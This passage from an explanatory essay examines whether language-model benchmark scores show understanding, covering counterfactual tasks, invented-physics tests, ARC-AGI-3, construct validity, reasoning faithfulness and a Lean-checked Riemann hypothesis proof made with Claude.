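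Ambiguity doesn't explain some of the original failures. One problem gives the current prices of school supplies, mentions that they were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

Newer models may also have been trained on the test material. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates along with the problems, so, as with EWoK, filling the templates with new values may not rule out memorization.

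### Addition in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) went further by changing the rules of familiar tasks. In base 9, for example, digits carry at nine instead of ten. The sum 45 + 36 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over, so you write 2 and carry 1. The procedure is the same in both bases, but a memorised base-10 answer to this sum would be wrong in base 9.

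"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested four models of the time, including GPT-4, on 11 familiar tasks with changed rules. In one, the models worked with a programming language identical to Python except that it counts list positions from one instead of zero. In another, they judged whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. Others involved retuned guitars and maps with rotated compass directions.

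A model might fail a task because it didn't take in the new rule, so the researchers paired each task with an easier control question. For base 9, they asked which number follows 18. The answer is 20, and a model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start. If a model passes the control question but fails the task, the failure is less likely to come from misunderstanding the instructions.

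The models usually did better than chance under the new rules but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones, even when they did well on the control questions. For example, GPT-4 could draw a line in the right place on an upside-down canvas but then drew a house the right way up. All the models were better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rare. This is good evidence that familiarity matters, because the difficulty of the arithmetic doesn't easily explain why they did better in base 8 than in base 9. Giving GPT-4 sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap between its addition in base 10 and in other bases but didn't close it.

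However, the models did more than recite. Those that did better on the usual tasks generally did better on the altered ones, and GPT-4 had trouble with the same guitar chords under both tunings. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can occur together.

It is less clear that a person would do better. Most people know by heart that 7 + 5 is 12, so their ordinary addition is partly recitation too, and they would be slower and make more mistakes in base 9. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could still get the right answers with enough time, but they did not test anyone. Some altered tasks also involve an extra step. To find the seventh note of a melody in an unusual key, a musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it. A lower score may then reflect the transposing, although needing to transpose is a sign of having learned the melody in one key.

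The control questions can't rule this out, because they are easier than the tasks. If a model has a 98% chance of getting each column of a sum right in base 10 and an 80% chance in base 9, it will get about 96% of two-column sums right in base 10 and 64% in base 9. It might still count in base 9 without a mistake.

### Invented physics

Counting from one and adding in base 8 are unusual but well documented. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on laws of nature that are mostly false. The models had to discover the laws from 10 to 12 observations in everyday language. In one world, force determines speed instead of acceleration (*F* = *mv*), so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops when they let go. In another, based on Aristotle's physics, heavier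 things fall faster. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system, such as the swing of a pendulum or the temperature of a sealed cup, shrinks by 1% a second.

Each trial had four stages. The model inferred rules from the observations, restated them precisely, predicted what would happen in new situations, and reviewed its own work. Each stage took place in a new session, and the model carried over only the written output of earlier stages. To pass, a model had to succeed at the first three stages, and in the first two worlds its rules also had to be well organised. Each model had five trials in each world, 45 in total.

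| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Six passes out of 15 are compatible with a true pass rate from about 20% to 64%, and zero passes out of 15 are compatible with a rate of up to about 20%. Five trials are far too few to rank the models, and Zhang presents the results only as a description of these trials.

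The strict definition of a pass also leaves out a good deal of success. GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five *F* = *mv* trials, but failed three of them only because its rules were redundant or badly organised. Zhang reports that Gemini fell back on ordinary physics in four of its five trials in that world. But all 45 numerical predictions there, including Gemini's, were correct, which is hard to explain if Gemini was using Newton's law.

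Some failures concern vocabulary. The instructions banned words such as "mass", "friction" and "energy", even to deny that they applied, and Claude lost credit in Aristotle's world for calling some bodies "denser". In another trial, it predicted that a feather would fall straight down in an airless chamber, when it was supposed to reject the idea of a vacuum, as Aristotle did. It isn't obvious that anyone could infer this from everyday observations.

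The numerical predictions in Decay World are the most informative result. None of the 60 had the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size, usually because the model had treated energy as the thing that decays. The energy of a weight on a spring depends on the square of how far it swings. If energy shrinks by 1% a second, the swing shrinks by only about 0.5%, so a swing of 10 cm would still be about 6 cm after 100 seconds. According to the observations, it was 3.7 cm. The models had evidently replaced the given rule with a familiar one. Still, 62% of the predictions were right, and a model with that accuracy would get all four numerical predictions in a trial right only 15% of the time, so the zero in the table makes the models look worse than they were.

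The grading adds more uncertainty. Two language models judged every answer, and a person settled their disagreements. Of 18 disputed verdicts in Decay World, the OpenAI judge got 16 wrong because it reported banned words that were not in the answer or flagged words that were not banned. The person's review could not catch mistakes that both judges made. The study also has no human baseline.

### Games without instructions

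Even in an invented world, a model can use what it knows about how physical laws are usually written. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to rely as little as possible on prior knowledge. It consists of simple game-like environments that use no language and require no facts about the world, only basic notions such as objects and counting. Players get no instructions, so they have to try actions, see what changes, work out the goal and then reach it. People could solve all the environments, while the leading models of the time scored under 1%. The score takes into account how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a model that eventually finished a game by trial and error would get little credit.

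By November 2026, models had largely caught up. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The March result was therefore not evidence of a lasting limit on language models.

The model was the same in both setups, so the 30-point difference comes from how the test was run. As with probabilities and written answers, a low score on one setup can understate what a model can do. But an adapted setup may also handle part of the task for the model, for instance by keeping track of what the model has already tried. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, and the adapted one is better evidence of what Astra can achieve with suitable support.

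The rise from under 1% also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from a general ability to deal with new situations. Once a test is public, developers can train models on similar games, even if the games used for scoring stay secret. Such task contamination would make an unprecedented kind of problem familiar. A new set of environments with a different format would help to separate general ability from the effects of this training, provided that people found the new set no harder than the old one.

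## What a score must show before it counts as understanding

A score describes a model's answers to particular questions. If you treat it as evidence of understanding, you add several assumptions, which are easier to check one at a time. Suppose a model scores 95% on a test like the hardest level of COMPS, where it has to work out which of two invented creatures can fly. This table lists conclusions you might draw from that score, each going further than the one above it.

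| Conclusion | Further assumption |
|---|---|
| The model would do about as well on more questions of this kind | The questions are a fair sample, and the model had not met them in training |
| It can infer a creature's properties from its category | No shortcut gives the same answers |
| It can do this when a user asks in ordinary words | The result does not depend on the readout |
| It understands categories | The rest of understanding comes with this one ability |

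The keystone questions of the Potemkin study rest on the last assumption, which is riskier for models than for people.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had this problem with personality and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote a classic paper on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Researchers judge it from several kinds of evidence. A test should cover the whole ability, so a test of property inheritance should not use only birds. Its results should agree with the results of other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with the results of tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

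BBQ, a test of social bias, illustrates the last requirement. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that models' accuracy rankings on BBQ correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests.

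Many test designers offer no evidence on such questions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started from 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, screening with a language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

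| What the papers did | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper sometimes disagreed. Agreement between two reviewers averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which on a yes-or-no question means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Still, only very large errors could turn 16% into a majority.

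Bean and colleagues recommend that if a benchmark requires knowledge it isn't meant to measure, researchers should test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. COMPS makes this possible, because researchers can count only the wug items whose basic fact the model knows. Bean and colleagues also note that GSM8K, a school mathematics test, requires arithmetic as well as reasoning, and they suggest letting a model answer with an expression that a computer evaluates. Phi-2's results support this suggestion, since its score fell when the numbers in the problems were changed, but not when it could write a program to do the arithmetic.

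Desai and colleagues also examined whether knowledge and reasoning benchmarks measure different things. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Model rankings on knowledge benchmarks correlated with those on reasoning benchmarks about as strongly as rankings on different reasoning benchmarks correlated with one another.

They then tried to predict models' answers to single questions, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate scores improved the predictions by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by only 0.011 for a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning one. The improvement was 0.062 when tests of refusing harmful requests were paired with tests of refusing harmless ones, so the method can detect a difference when there is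 one.

Knowledge and reasoning could still be different abilities. The open models alone ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and a model that is better in general will tend to do better on both kinds of benchmark. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability would correlate among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Experiments that change one thing for the same model, as *KLEAR* did by supplying the facts, separate knowledge from its use much better. Even so, Desai and colleagues' result is a good reason not to treat a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark as a measure of reasoning in particular.

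A benchmark's format also affected the rankings. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

### Competence and performance

A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". The linguist Noam Chomsky called such underlying knowledge "competence" and its use on a given occasion "performance". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that people who compare humans with machines should take this distinction as seriously as psychologists who study infants and animals do.

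Babies stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall and that they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know the toys will fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. To test this, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure is better evidence of a missing ability than silence would have been, because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

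Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair, with examples from image recognition:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a program label it a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers required the changes to work through a simulated human retina, the altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.
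- **Give people the machine's limits.** A program labelled a pattern of bars a crossword puzzle. This seems absurd, but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the program more often than chance.
- **Give each a suitable version of the task.** People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Programs seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had selected the patches using human viewers. With patches selected for the programs, the programs' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

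Measuring a small language model's probabilities instead of questioning it is an example of the third kind of accommodation, because it removes task demands that have little to do with the knowledge being tested. Comparisons can also be unfair because researchers score nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Assuming that everybody would drive to the car wash would be an example, since more than a quarter of the people in Rapidata's poll chose to walk.

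Some differences between people and models remain even when the comparison is fair. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. People did better, so human limits couldn't explain the gap, and neither could the answer choices, which were the same two for people and networks.

Success needs as much scrutiny as failure, because a model can give the same answers as people for different reasons. It is useful to follow a failure with a test that removes a possible obstacle, and a success with one where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. The COMPS experiments did both, using worked examples to remove uncertainty about the task and reversing the order of the creatures to show which models had only copied a position from the examples.

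### Is varied behavior enough?

People judge one another's understanding by what they say and do. Universities award degrees without examining students' brains, and it seems arbitrary to require evidence from inside a model that has passed equally searching tests. Those tests would have to include invented words to rule out recall, matched pairs to rule out fixed preferences, several ways of reading out the model's answers, and situations unlike any in the training text. A shortcut matters because it fails in some cases, so if years of searching found no case where a model failed, there would be little reason to keep calling its method a shortcut.

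Mancoridis and colleagues are closer to this view than their criticism of benchmarks suggests. They define understanding a concept as correctly judging every relevant text, by whatever process. They object only to inferring understanding from a few questions designed for people.

Nobody can test every case. If a model answers 300 questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be 1%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of a perfect run (0.99 to the power of 300). Even this estimate covers only questions of the same kind. On COMPS, the largest GPT-3 model did well with one invented creature but fell below chance when a distractor came between the creature's introduction and the property being tested. A more varied behavioral test would have caught this failure, but there is no way of knowing in advance how much variety is enough.

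The view would be hard to maintain if models kept passing broad, well-controlled tests and then failing on simple variations that nobody had thought of. It would gain support if researchers kept looking for such variations and found none.

### Judging the steps

*Measuring AI Reasoning* argues that answers alone are insufficient because very different processes can produce the same answer. One exam question asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. A person who has memorised the term "appeal to ignorance" can answer it, but someone who has never met the term can't work it out. Another question asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are, and the answer is "populated areas". Associating "people" with "populated" is enough to answer correctly, and this is comprehension in the guide's sense.

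Reasoning, by contrast, is a search for intermediate ideas that connect the question to the answer. The guide describes it as a series of states:

*s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), …, *s*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ₋₁)

Here *x* is the question, each state *s* holds what the search has found so far, and each *f* is a step chosen based on the state before it. The search stops at the first state that meets the goal, so the number of steps *k* isn't fixed in advance. Suppose a model receives fifty statements such as "a blicket is a dax" in random order and must work out whether blickets breathe. It has to follow the chain from name to name until it reaches a creature already known to breathe. The ordinary COMPS items need only the same one or two steps every time, so they barely test reasoning in this sense.

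A standard language model does a fixed amount of sequential computation for each token, so some chains of reasoning are too long for it to follow before it starts to answer. It can follow longer chains by writing down each step and building on it. The guide therefore recommends checking whether the written steps are valid and faithful. Steps are valid if each is correct and they are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They are faithful if the model relied on them to reach its answer. To test faithfulness, a researcher can change an important step and check whether the answer changes as it should.

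Reading a model's reasoning steps can reveal problems that don't show up in its score. Graded on its answer alone, Perplexity's Sonar would have been marked correct for choosing to drive to the car wash, but its argument about food and pollution gave no reason to expect the right answer next time.

Critics object that written reasoning may be a rationalisation. In some experiments, models gave the same answer after researchers had cut the reasoning short or planted errors in it. In response, the guide recommends measuring faithfulness and training models to improve it. This is sensible, but until someone has measured it for a particular model, that model's written steps are weak evidence of how it reached its answer. The planted-error test can also mislead, because a model that detects the error and ignores it will give the same answer as before and look unfaithful. And the repeated sentence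 "Let me think." improved Gemini's recall without providing any reasoning steps that a reader could evaluate.

A good test of this position would be to have some people predict a model's future mistakes from its answers alone and others from its answers and steps. If the steps didn't improve the predictions, there would be much less reason to examine them.

### A nonhuman kind of understanding

In 2023 Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, raised the possibility that language models understand in a different way from people. People learn from far less text and rely on concepts tied to experience, while models draw on statistical patterns in more text than anyone could read. If models do understand differently, we may learn little about them from tests that measure understanding in people.

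Later work makes the argument more specific. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that models may misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. Queloz and Beckmann point out that a model may use one mechanism to define a concept and another to judge cases. If they are right, a model's failure on a test designed for people is as hard to interpret as a pass.

The idea does make predictions, although it could easily become an excuse for any failure. If it is right, models should have some abilities without the others that accompany them in people, and people and models should find different questions difficult. The evidence is mixed. On EWoK, word frequency predicted which items models got right but hardly affected people. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself about its own examples, yet often failed to produce good ones. But *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that people and models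 failed in similar ways on altered problems about causes and effects.

To find out whether tests designed for people are also valid for models, researchers would need to give both groups the same questions across many subjects and compare their errors item by item. Closely matching errors would be strong evidence that the tests are valid for models. The correlations that Desai and colleagues found can't replace this comparison because no people took the tests. They show only that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

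### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence that models can do more than recall comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. As Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

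*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several checking programs accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumption.

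Memorisation can't explain this result, because there was no known proof to memorise. Loose association can't explain it either, because the checkers would have rejected the proof over a single invalid step. The test has unusually good construct validity as a measure of mathematical reasoning, since the only way to pass is to prove the theorem, and shortcuts such as favouring a familiar answer don't help. Every step is valid by the standards of *Measuring AI Reasoning*, although the finished proof doesn't record how Alpöge and Claude found it.

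Levent Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis is evidence about a person and a model working together. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and doubts that current AI could have succeeded alone. But models don't always need so much help to produce new mathematics. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites a report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

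The proof also depended on knowledge. A number theorist whom Torres cites says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof therefore shows that a model can help combine a large body of knowledge in a new way, but it doesn't measure knowledge and reasoning separately.

A valid proof also doesn't show that its author can explain it. This one ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out in ordinary mathematical prose. Rubinstein used Claude and other AI systems to draft a 265-page guide, but its second version still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Asking models to turn the proof into something mathematicians can learn from is a separate test, and it is closer to what many mathematicians mean by understanding.

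Success on a hard problem also doesn't establish reliability on easy ones. A valid proof counts no matter how many attempts failed before it, and a checker can identify it. A model with an independent 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt has about a 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts. Someone who asks an everyday question usually gets one answer and has no checker, so a model that was right 1% of the time would be useless to them.

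Another difference is that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis specifies exactly what has to be proved, whereas the car wash question leaves out a fact its answer depends on, so the model has to supply it. Skill at following long chains of inference may not help a model that has started from the wrong description of the problem.

Opinions differ on how far such skill will spread. Williams thinks models may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would include everyday questions with clear answers, such as those in CORE-100, which a simple program can grade. But training models on such questions would also make the questions familiar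 to the models. CORE-100's published results predate the proof by four months, so they don't show how reliable the newest models are on such questions.
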